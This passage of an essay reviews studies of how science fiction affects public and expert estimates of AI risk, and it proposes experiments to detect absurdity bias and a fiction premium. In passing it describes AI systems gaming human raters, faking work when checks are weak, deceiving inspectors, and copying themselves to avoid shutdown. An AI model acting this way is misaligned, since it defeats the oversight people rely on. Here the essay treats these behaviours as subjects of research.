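People who described AI as dangerous supported it less, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Those who mentioned science fiction supported it about as much as everyone else. The amount of science fiction people watched did not predict their support in March or any change in it by the autumn. Following technology news did predict an increase in support.

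The overall result may differ between groups. Watching more science fiction went with lower support among people who often discussed technology with friends and family, but with higher support among those who often followed technology news. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly favourable to AI, may affect how people interpret what they see in films. Including these combinations in the analysis raised the share of variation explained only slightly, from 48.5 to 49.3 per cent. All of the answers also date from before ChatGPT, when few people had used an advanced AI system.

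Support for AI differs from beliefs about what will happen. In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults how likely it was that people would develop two technologies that exist only in fiction: mind uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) and terraforming (changing another planet so that humans can live on it). Participants also reported how often they watched science fiction, how immersed they felt in it and how closely they followed science and technology news. All answers were on a scale from 0 to 3.

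Each extra point of immersion was associated with a rise of 0.09 in the perceived likelihood of mind uploading and 0.16 in that of terraforming. After allowing for immersion, how much people watched was not significantly associated with either. This fits the laboratory finding that absorption matters more than exposure. But following the news had a stronger association than immersion did, at 0.29 for each technology, so if the influence of films is a concern, science journalism may be one too.

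The survey can't show what caused what. Someone who already expects mind uploading may enjoy films about it more. The immersion score also partly measures viewing, because people who rarely watched science fiction received a zero. The questions were not about AI failure, and expecting a technology to arrive is different from expecting it to do harm. Many people would welcome a second habitable planet, for example.

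An experiment with a film avoids the problem of telling cause from effect. Appel and colleagues showed some students *Robot & Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief and his robot carer, and others a film from the same year without any robots. The results covered 56 students. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what such robots could do, by a full point on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost the same two weeks later. But they were not significantly more willing to use one. With so few students, the study could have missed an effect of half a point on willingness. Still, the film clearly had a larger effect on how well people could picture the robot than on whether they wanted one.

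### Sixty students in Budapest

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) designed their interviews to separate the futures people can picture from the ones they expect. They interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest. None studied science or engineering, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. Thirty interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and thirty between October 2024 and February 2025. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future and a very good one involving AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student thought would really happen.

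More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about than the good one. They described uprisings, rule by machines and people with nothing left to do, and about a third used a film title as shorthand. One answered simply, "Like the Matrix!" For the good future, students hoped for better healthcare or robots that wash the dishes, but most of their descriptions were vague or looked much like the present with more gadgets. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it largely to a shortage of hopeful science fiction.

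Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting. Only 11 per cent of people in the American survey did so, but they had answered one short question about AI. The students talked for at least half an hour and had to invent a disaster. Some students knew the plots only from jokes and conversations. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

Of the eight students who said that science fiction had not influenced them, seven (88 per cent) had brought it up unprompted. So had 43 of the other 52 students (83 per cent). Because the rates are so similar, the seven mentions are weak evidence that those students were wrong about themselves. A person can also mention *The Terminator* in order to reject it, as one student did after noticing that *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner* had been her first thoughts.

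#### A kernel of truth, a century away

Only two students thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it completely unrealistic. Most of the others thought the films greatly exaggerated a little truth. They thought the worst outcomes were only partly possible and typically put them 100 to 200 years in the future. They thought robots that make daily life easier were much more achievable.

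This is more careful than treating a film as a forecast, but it can still go wrong. The students adjusted the whole plot, making it milder and moving it further into the future. That may be reasonable for an army of robots. But films also show AIs learning to satisfy their judges instead of doing what the judges want, and researchers have already measured part of that behavior in existing models. Anyone who postpones it by a century along with the robot army is judging when it will happen by the story's surface features.

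By the second round of interviews, many students had used ChatGPT or similar tools, and they relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by machines. Some thought recent progress made science fiction look more realistic, while others felt that using AI had shown how exaggerated the films were. The two rounds involved different students, so experience with AI may not fully explain the change.

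Sixty students from one city cannot represent the public, and interviews reveal only the influences that people notice or express. Readers in the laboratory experiments often forgot whether a story was supposed to be true, so people may well underestimate what they have absorbed from fiction. Even so, the interviews fit the *Robot & Frank* experiment and Brewer and colleagues' survey. Films seem to have a large effect on which AI futures people can picture, and a smaller effect on which futures they expect or how they feel about AI. The laboratory experiments show that fiction can mislead people about ordinary facts, but none of these studies measured whether a film raised anyone's estimate of how likely a particular AI failure is.

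### Do people dismiss dangers that sound like films?

The evidence about the opposite error is thinner. Vicsek and Pinter suggest, based on the interviews, that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns resemble science-fiction plots, but they did not measure this. They also argue, based on other research into how people respond to distant threats, that people who place the most vivid dangers far in the future will feel less need to act now.

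Some of the students' comments suggest this. A few found the films so negative that they became more positive about AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. But a student who thinks a robot uprising is centuries away may have good reasons unrelated to films. To show that resemblance to science fiction causes people to dismiss a danger, researchers would have to describe the same danger to different people, with and without the science fiction elements.

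Young and Carpenter's experiment comes close to this, since it changed only the name of the weapons. If sounding like a film made people take the danger less seriously, opposition should have fallen when they read "killer robots", and on average it did not. But two words are much less than a film-like story, and "killer" is alarming even without "robots". The average could also hide two opposite reactions. For example, the phrase might turn 50 people in a group of 500 against the weapons and lead another 50 to drop their opposition because they thought the campaigners were being silly. Total opposition would then stay the same, even though both biases had affected the answers.

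Brewer and colleagues describe another experiment, published by Bingaman and colleagues in 2021, that combined messages about AI with pictures. Some people read about AI as a source of progress and others as a danger that could get out of control. The pictures showed either friendly robots or menacing machines, including Skynet. Support for AI was lowest among people who read the warning and saw the menacing pictures. The warning and the pictures seem to have reinforced each other, whereas Skynet should have weakened the warning if a resemblance to films discredits warnings. However, the menacing pictures were both more frightening and more like a hostile-AI film than the friendly ones, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. It also measured support for AI, and people can turn against a technology without thinking a disaster any more likely.

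Hoes and Gilardi asked about likelihood, but their headlines differed in the danger they described, not in style. The idea that the public dismisses AI dangers for sounding like films is therefore plausible but poorly supported. The two experiments closest to testing it found no sign of it on average, but both would have missed it in a minority of people if others had reacted the opposite way.

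## What is known about experts

Experts can avoid both biases in a way most people can't, by judging the mechanism of a failure story directly. An engineer who trains language models can ask whether the training would reward cheating, without needing to consider whether a story about a cheating AI sounds like a film. But people who know a subject can still be swayed by a good plot. Most of the forecasters in Istanbul who gave a higher probability to the longer story about Poland were professional analysts.

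Very little research directly tests whether these biases affect AI experts. No published experiment seems to have described the same failure mechanism to experts in plain and film-like versions and compared their estimates. Existing studies record what experts believe, what they have read and how far they change their minds, but bias is only one of several possible explanations for each result.

### Campaigners and academic papers

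For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter (2016) interviewed leading campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons and observed their events. She found that fiction had shaped the setting in which they argued, but had not driven their views in the way commentators often assume when they attribute the campaigners' fears to films.

According to a student's summary of Carpenter's argument, Knowt's *Carpenter four Myths about science fiction reading notes* (2026), the International Committee for Robot Arms Control formed in 2009 out of concern about the laws of war, early campaigners kept their distance from science fiction, and journalists were already using film references before the campaign began in 2013.

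The dates are good evidence that the campaign did not bring films into the debate, but weaker evidence about where the campaigners' own worries came from, since *The Terminator* had been out for 25 years by 2009. Campaigners also have a professional reason to say that the law persuaded them, not a film. Still, their caution suggests that they expected a resemblance to science fiction to hurt their credibility.

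Academic writing about AI can be dramatic too. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found apocalyptic language, predictions of a sudden takeover, and the assumption that machines would become conscious. Hardly any of the papers discussed the chips, money and politics that such an AI would depend on. Novelists who reduce a technological revolution to one machine leave out much the same things, but so do theorists who want a simple model. Bareis and colleagues are critics of this literature, and they did not check whether papers on pandemics or nuclear war are any less dramatic, so we can't tell whether the drama is a sign of weak arguments.

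### Familiarity and concern

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who replied rated how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent thought such risks were generally overstated.

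One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. People who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field calls the link between familiarity and concern strong, but this correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. The difference was clearer when respondents were asked whether we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Among people who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that we can, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

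Field suggests that much of the experts' scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the technical arguments, which are less well known than the cartoonish versions of the danger in public discussion, such as *The Terminator*. If so, some experts are rejecting a film plot without ever having considered the stronger, technical arguments. One respondent, asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, described AIs that become conscious and "try to eliminate humans like many movies". The respondent clearly had the film version in mind, but may have known of others.

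The correlation could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. It may also depend on very few people. The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven of them, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. They were far less likely than the other respondents to call the risks overstated. If they also scored two or three points higher on the five-level familiarity scale, those seven people could produce a correlation of about −0.2 even if familiarity made no difference among everyone else.

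On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers' average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.57 for people in industry. Professional interest would produce a gap like this, because safety researchers' jobs depend on the problem being serious and industry jobs depend on selling AI. But people also choose careers that fit what they already believe, so there would probably be a gap even if salaries had no effect on anyone's judgement.

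Fiction could also have made some experts more worried. Fifty-one per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in advanced AIs, though only 37 per cent knew even a little about instrumental convergence. At least 14 per cent of respondents therefore held this view without knowing the standard argument for it by that name. They may have got the view from fictional AIs such as HAL, worked it out for themselves, or met the argument under another name.

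Field also gave each participant one of four texts to read. One was a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and another was an ordinary news article that did not mention extinction. Opinions hardly changed, and the effects of these two texts did not clearly differ. One participant complained about a reading, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." The results are mildly reassuring about experts' resistance to vivid stories, but only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect.

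### An evening at Harvard

A larger change appeared at a public event at Harvard in March 2026, mostly among people new to the subject. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed it with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. People answered by choosing a range, and 89 of the roughly 180 present did so both before and after the event.

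| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before.

We would expect newcomers to change their estimates more than experts even if everyone were perfectly reasonable, because a good argument should move people who are hearing it for the first time more than people who have already taken it into account. The same pattern would appear if newcomers were gullible and fell for a gripping story that experts saw through, or if experts had stopped listening, so the pattern alone does not show which explanation is right.

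There were only ten experts, so the 20 per cent who lowered their estimates were two people. If each of the two had been equally likely to raise or lower their estimate, both would have lowered it a quarter of the time. It is slightly more informative that no expert raised their estimate. But if each expert had been as likely to do so as someone in the next most familiar group, the chance that none of the ten did would still have been about one in twelve. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the possibility that models trained on human writing will understand human values better.

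The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Their median estimate before Soares spoke was around 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. People so ready to take the danger seriously may be easier to persuade than most. Some may also have felt expected to give a higher figure after the talk, although the survey was anonymous. Soares, whose arguments were being tested, was also one of the two researchers.

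### Eight weeks of argument

An hour may be too short to change an expert's mind. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that allowed much longer. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI.

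Over eight weeks the participants read, argued online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The table gives the median answers.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
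| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI surpasses people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI has one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI rather than to anything the sceptics had said. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, excluding one who was correcting a typo.

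To each side, the other's view looks like one of the biases. The sceptics' probability of 1 in 1,000 is the sort of figure people give when a claim merely sounds absurd. The concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, and one sceptic accused them of "gaming out doom-loop scenarios" with like-minded people.

But the sceptics accepted some claims that sounded like science fiction. They were as confident as the other group that AI would surpass people at nearly all valuable mental work, and they thought very bad outcomes fairly likely in the long run. If strangeness alone had made them sceptical, they should have doubted these claims too. However, the students in Budapest also accepted frightening futures if they were a century or two away, and a date of 2450 could be a more sophisticated version of the same habit.

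Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and thought people might fare no better beside a more intelligent species. Both groups appealed to past experience, but they disagreed about which experience AI most resembles. Misunderstanding seems less likely to explain the disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

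The small changes aren't proof of stubbornness either. A consistent forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later. If her estimate is now 0.1 per cent, she can expect at most a 10 per cent chance of ever reaching 1 per cent, because that chance alone would bring the average to 0.1 per cent. Experts in other fields often keep their views too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars about joint projects with their opponents. About 34 per cent reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported that they had not, and most of the others said it was complicated.

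The institute chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups does not show how experts in general are divided. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the concerned participants. Many of the concerned group worked on AI safety, while the superforecasters had earned their reputations mostly on questions that resolved within two years. Both groups said they would change their estimates considerably if their own peers did. That could be conformity, or a sensible assumption that trusted colleagues had learned something.

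The sceptics named evidence that would change their views, such as a finding by METR or a similar group that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The Hugging Face attack was a real demonstration rather than a theoretical argument, though not quite what they described. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether the sceptics respond to such evidence as they said they would.

### Newer panels

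*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds between September and November 2025. They saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took extra precautions. The average estimate was 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities and about 17 per cent for misalignment.

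These figures look far higher than those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on a standing panel surveyed in May and June 2026. Its median expert gave AI a 1 per cent chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if progress is rapid, and 0.08 per cent if it is slow. Most of the difference probably comes from the questions, since Saeri and colleagues counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe even if nobody died. They also reported averages, which a few very high estimates can raise, whereas the institute reported medians.

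Neither panel measured bias, but both offer hints. Experts in the first survey rated false information among the five most severe risks, so they were not simply ranking dangers by how dramatic they would look in a film. But Saeri and colleagues warn that people may picture a security disaster more easily than a gradual social change, which could have raised the ratings of dramatic risks. Some experts had nominated themselves for the survey, and each rated only the risks they claimed to know about, which could have given worried people more weight. Experts disagreed more about misalignment and dangerous capabilities, which have no historical record, than about risks such as cybercrime.

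The institute also asked about a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Experts put the probability at 62 per cent, superforecasters at 70 per cent and the public at 35 per cent. The forecasters mostly expected such a disaster to come from cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. The public may underrate these disasters because they make poor films, as Bostrom's good-story bias would predict, but experts may also know more about how infrastructure fails.

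Forecasts of what AI can do are easier to check. In a 2022 tournament, experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Absurdity bias could have led experts to expect progress too late, but so could extending a trend that later sped up. The result is also weak evidence about whether experts underestimate the chance that AI will do harm.

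### Why disagreement doesn't show who is biased

Experts disagree about AI's progress as well as its dangers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) traced about half of the variation in forecasts from the institute's standing panel to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. Such disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that somebody has made a mistake. According to a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start with identical probabilities and have common knowledge of one another's current estimates and rationality. Real experts do not start with identical probabilities, and they can't be sure that everyone else is rational or reporting an honest estimate. Their disagreement shows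 that at least one of the theorem's conditions fails, but it doesn't show which condition or which experts fail to meet it.

People who start with different estimates can move further apart while responding correctly to the same evidence. Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of a danger at 0.1 per cent and a worried colleague puts it at 20 per cent. Both then see an experimental result that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The sceptic's odds rise from 1:999 to 10:999, a probability of about 1 per cent. The colleague's odds rise from 1:4 to 10:4, or about 71 per cent. The gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to about 70.

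Experts who agree about everything else can also reach different estimates because they dispute a single assumption. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Two experts who accept those figures but expect different rates of progress will give different overall estimates, and an outsider who sees only those estimates might call one complacent or the other a fantasist.

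Taking the middle of the range doesn't solve the problem, because the evidence could support the sceptic's 0.1 per cent, the colleague's 20 per cent, or a figure such as 3 per cent, which would make both of them wrong. Agreement among experts wouldn't settle the matter either, because experts who grew up with the same films could share a bias.

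## Tests that could reveal either bias

A single estimate of how likely an AI failure is doesn't show whether the person who gave it is biased. Researchers can learn more by changing something that shouldn't affect the estimate and seeing whether it does. This works even if they don't know how likely the failure really is. If events have since settled the question, they can also compare people's judgements with what happened.

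Some of the methods come from what *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) calls "science fiction science", which means experiments on technologies that don't exist yet. Researchers show people controlled versions of a possible future and measure how they react. In one experiment, people around the world made over 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash.

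Rahwan and colleagues describe three threats to experiments about future technology. People may fail to imagine how they would behave in the future, the real technology may differ from the one in the experiment, and society may have changed by the time it arrives. These threats matter less in a test for bias, which concerns how people judge a story today. But Rahwan and colleagues also warn that readers of a short description fill in the gaps themselves, sometimes with settings from science fiction they know. In a test for bias, this could be the effect the researchers are looking for, or it could spoil the comparison.

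### The same story in different words

The most direct test uses the ratings story from the first section, in which a model learns to pursue high ratings and, when checks are weak, produces work that only looks good. A researcher randomly assigns half of a group to read the story as a technical paragraph and the other half to read it as a film plot, then asks everyone how likely a company is to find this behaviour in one of its systems within three years.

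Suppose the technical readers answer 12 per cent on average. An average of 6 per cent from the film readers would suggest an absurdity discount, and 20 per cent would suggest a fiction premium. Both versions describe the same mechanism, which can't have two probabilities, so at least one group's average must be wrong.

The result doesn't show which group's estimate is biased. The film plot might make readers' estimates too low, or the textbook tone of the technical paragraph might make them too high. A third version in everyday words would help distinguish these explanations. If its readers also answer 6 per cent, as the film-plot readers did, the technical wording probably raised the estimate.

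Changes in wording that have nothing to do with films can also have large effects. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some how likely machines were to outperform people at every task by certain years, and others how many years it would take for that to reach certain probabilities. The first group's answers put an even chance 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away. A difference in how people judge one technical paragraph and one film plot could likewise come from a quirk of either text, so a researcher needs several stories, and several writers for each style.

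#### Reactions that cancel out

Opposite reactions could cancel out here, as they may have done in the "killer robots" experiment. If the film plot leads half of its readers to answer 6 per cent instead of 12, and the other half to answer 18, the average is still 12 per cent. A wider spread in the film readers' answers than in the technical readers' would hint at this, but confusion about the plot could also cause it.

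Questioning the same people more than once helps. Kestin and Soares matched each person's answers from before and after the Harvard event, so they could see which way each person's estimate had moved, as well as the rise in the median to 70 per cent.

Someone who has just answered 12 per cent for the technical version of a story may repeat that figure for the film version to be consistent. To avoid this, a researcher could use ten stories and give each person five in technical words and five as film plots, with the split chosen at random for each person. Someone who consistently rates the film plots lower probably applies a discount. Some stories are more likely than others, so most people would rate the two sets somewhat differently by chance. A comparison group that reads all ten in technical words would show how large a gap to expect between two random sets of five.

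#### Whether the wording adds information

The test also assumes that readers of both versions picture the same events. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) explains why this assumption often fails. People who read that a country is "a democracy" also change their beliefs about where it is. If they are then less willing to attack it, the reason could be its supposed location rather than its form of government. Of the scenario-based experiments reviewed in the paper, only 14 per cent showed any sign that the researchers were aware of the problem.

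In the ratings story, the phrase "an artificial mind that has studied its judges" may suggest a conscious machine, or one far more capable than today's. A reader who pictures such a machine and answers 6 per cent has judged a different story from the one intended. Another reader may decide from the phrase that the writer doesn't know much about AI.

Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo questions, which ask about background facts that the change of wording shouldn't affect. Here, a researcher could ask how capable the system is, whether it is conscious and how much the writer knows about AI. If both groups give similar answers, the style itself is more likely to explain the gap in their estimates. If their answers differ, the wording changed the mechanism readers had in mind. Those readers may still be biased, because films may mislead people by making them picture a conscious machine where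 the text describes none.

Dafoe and colleagues also tried three ways to prevent the problem. Asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract didn't work. Stating background details worked for those details and closely related ones, so both versions of the ratings story could state that the model is about as capable as today's chatbots. The third way was to explain the feature being tested with a chance event in the scenario, which tended to even out all the background beliefs but raised other issues. For the ratings story, researchers could tell readers that one engineer wrote both versions and tossed a coin to decide which to publish. Readers could then infer nothing about the writer from the style, although they might still picture different machines.

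#### The closest experiments so far

The experiment with the ratings story is a proposal. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment so far, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026, they gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems. One version used human-sounding language, such as "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the other used phrases such as "the mechanisms behind them". Another group read unedited articles about the dangers of AI. Everyone answered questions before and after reading, and the analysis covered 815 people.

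Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are if there is an effect with how probable they are if there is none. With both kinds of system combined, the evidence favoured no effect of human-sounding language on 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing control of AI, and was inconclusive on the other. The alarming articles did change views on AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of an effect. Confidence in safety testing also fell after reading, but the questions about it differed before and after, which may explain part of the fall. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the articles changed views about loss of control.

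This is good evidence that a few human-sounding phrases make little immediate difference, but weaker evidence about film plots, which change far more than a few phrases. The questions about control asked for agreement, not probabilities, and the comparison used averages, so opposite reactions could have cancelled out. Field also randomly assigned texts to AI experts, but the texts contained different arguments, and one was an older warning by Bill Joy that was mainly about other technologies. Any difference between the groups could therefore have come from the content.

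Rahwan and colleagues discuss more realistic methods that leave less to readers' imagination, such as mock apps and hidden human operators who pose as an AI. In a version of the ratings story, participants could rate the work of an assistant played by a hidden operator, who would start faking the work whenever participants had little time to check it. They would then all picture the same failure, which they had seen for themselves rather than in a film. But a vivid demonstration might make the failure seem more likely than it is, and participants might guess what the researchers hoped to find.

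### Adding a detail

Another test is to ask people for the probability of a general claim and of a more detailed version. The general claim might be "an AI trained on human ratings causes a serious accident by 2035", and the detailed one might add that the AI has been deceiving its inspectors. By the conjunction rule, anyone who rates the detailed claim as more probable has made an error, whatever the true risk.

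Researchers can test whether fiction is responsible by comparing a film-like detail, such as deception, with a dull one, such as a new timetable that gives inspectors less time. If people rate the claim about deception as more likely than the general claim, but don't do the same for the claim about the timetable, that suggests a fiction premium. An absurdity discount is harder to detect, because a new detail ought to lower the estimate and no rule determines by how much. Researchers can reduce this problem by adding words that hardly narrow the claim. If a story already describes inspectors accepting a model's faked work, adding "the machine has fooled its human masters" should barely change the estimate, so a large drop would suggest a discount.

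AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) included a version of the detail test, apparently unintentionally. AI researchers who were asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power gave a median estimate of 5 per cent. Others were asked the narrower question of how likely this was to happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, and their median was 10 per cent. AI Impacts suggested that the difference was due to either noise or the representativeness heuristic. Only 149 people answered the first question and 162 the second.

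Grace and colleagues repeated both questions in 2023 and added one with a time limit.

| Cause of extinction or similar | People | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances | 1,321 | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI | 661 | 51% |
| AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 41% |

The time limit lowered the estimates, as it should, but naming a cause did not. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 47 and 51 per cent about one time in eleven. A small gap can still double the median, because many people answer in round numbers. The median is at least 10 per cent if 51 per cent of people give at least that figure, but lower if only 47 per cent do. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reasonably describes the answers to the different wordings as similar.

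Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret. Different people answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves. The words "inability to control" may have reminded some respondents of a danger others overlooked, as with the forecasters who read about Poland.

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in the survey, complains that it asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism. Respondents may have imagined a robot uprising and dismissed it. The same pattern could then arise because people underrate the vague claim when it seems absurd, or because fiction leads them to overrate the detailed one.

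A better design asks each person about the general claim, then the detailed one, then the general one again, with unrelated questions in between. Suppose someone gives the general claim 5 per cent and the detailed one 10. If she then raises the general claim to at least 10, she had probably overlooked a possibility, but if she leaves it at 5, she has made the error of rating a detailed claim as more likely than the general claim that includes it. Putting the claims side by side would help people avoid this error, but it wouldn't show how they judge a story they read by itself.

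Experts' answers can also conflict when no film plot is involved. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but didn't give them the same chance of being able to take over every occupation until 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates are about 70 years apart. One possible cause is that the question about occupations followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon. An inconsistency is therefore evidence of a fiction premium only if dull details don't also produce it.

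### Tracing each element to a source

A judge can also list the claims in a failure story, write the best source beside each one, and cross out any that come only from fiction. Then she estimates the probability of what is left.

Removing a claim can't make a story less probable. If a judge's estimate falls when she crosses out the film elements, they must have been making the story seem more likely, which is a fiction premium. A rise is harder to interpret, because the estimate should rise somewhat when the story makes fewer claims. An absurdity discount may show up earlier, while she is tracing each claim to its source, if she labels one "science fiction" without looking for evidence and a colleague easily finds an experiment that supports it. Two judges should therefore trace the claims separately and compare their lists.

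People often don't know where their ideas came from. One student Vicsek and Pinter interviewed described a dictatorship run by robots and thought it was probably from a film, but he didn't know which one. Vicsek and Pinter also checked what students said about the influence of science fiction. That comes close to source tracing, but it concerned pictures of the future in general. Using source tracing to correct estimates of a particular failure is a proposal.

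The test can mislead if judges record where they first encountered an idea instead of what supports it now. Leo Szilard's fear of atomic weapons came partly from a novel, but by the time he acted on it, he also had support from physics. Judges also need to trace each source to its origin so they don't count the same evidence twice. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Scott Alexander worries that readers who already thought the Saudi city was a bad idea would treat his mockery as further evidence against it.

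### Comparing scenarios with plots and incidents

Researchers can also look for bias in the stories by comparing experts' scenarios with film plots and records of real AI incidents. This comparison requires some knowledge of the true risk, which the incident records partly provide. People who don't know the study's purpose would check each scenario, plot and incident for the same features, such as whether the machine hates people or acts alone. The researchers would need to choose the items by a fixed rule, such as taking the 50 highest-grossing films about AI, so that they couldn't pick plots that fit their theory.

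The table gives invented figures to show what each bias might look like.

| Feature | Films | Expert scenarios | Incidents | Possible bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI turns on people suddenly | 80% | 60% | 5% | Fiction premium |
| AIs cooperate in secret | 40% | 5% | 20% | Absurdity discount |

Experts may have good reasons for either pattern. Incidents involve existing systems, while many scenarios concern more capable ones that might fail differently. Incident records can also be misleading, as with the entry on GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker, and they can be incomplete. Nobody will report a model's faked work if it satisfies everyone, so a shortage of recorded cases is weak evidence against the ratings story.

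Some surveys provide data for such a comparison. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 AI researchers how much concern 11 scenarios deserved. The spread of false information came top, with 86 per cent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. When ranked by extreme concern, the two scenarios about AI systems with the wrong goals came seventh and tenth. It doesn't look as if fiction inflated concern about these two, but the researchers may have dismissed them because they seemed absurd, or may have judged them soundly. Grace and colleagues also point out that a scenario may cause concern because it would be especially bad, not because it is likely.

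*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* discusses a survey of people who work on AI alignment. Its writer expected respondents to rate the misuse of AI by people as more likely than futuristic scenarios, partly because misuse could do damage first, but they rated all of the scenarios about equally. Without a measure of the actual risks, we can't tell whether those equal ratings were correct.

Researchers could collect the public's ideas in a similar way. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes a survey that used 24 scenarios about a hypothetical AI tool. Some participants read only how people would use the tool, then named something that could go wrong and said how likely it was. Coders could mark those answers for the same features they mark in the films and incidents.

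### Scoring claims that have resolved

The most demanding test compares people's estimates of strange-sounding claims about AI with what actually happens. Researchers list claims with dates and rules for deciding the outcome, outsiders rate how strange and how film-like each one sounds, and forecasters give their probabilities. Absurdity bias would be a likely explanation if the strange claims came true more often than forecasters expected while the ordinary ones did not. Film-like claims coming true less often than expected would suggest a fiction premium. Researchers have to finish the list and collect the ratings before the outcomes are known, because a claim may no longer sound strange once it has come true.

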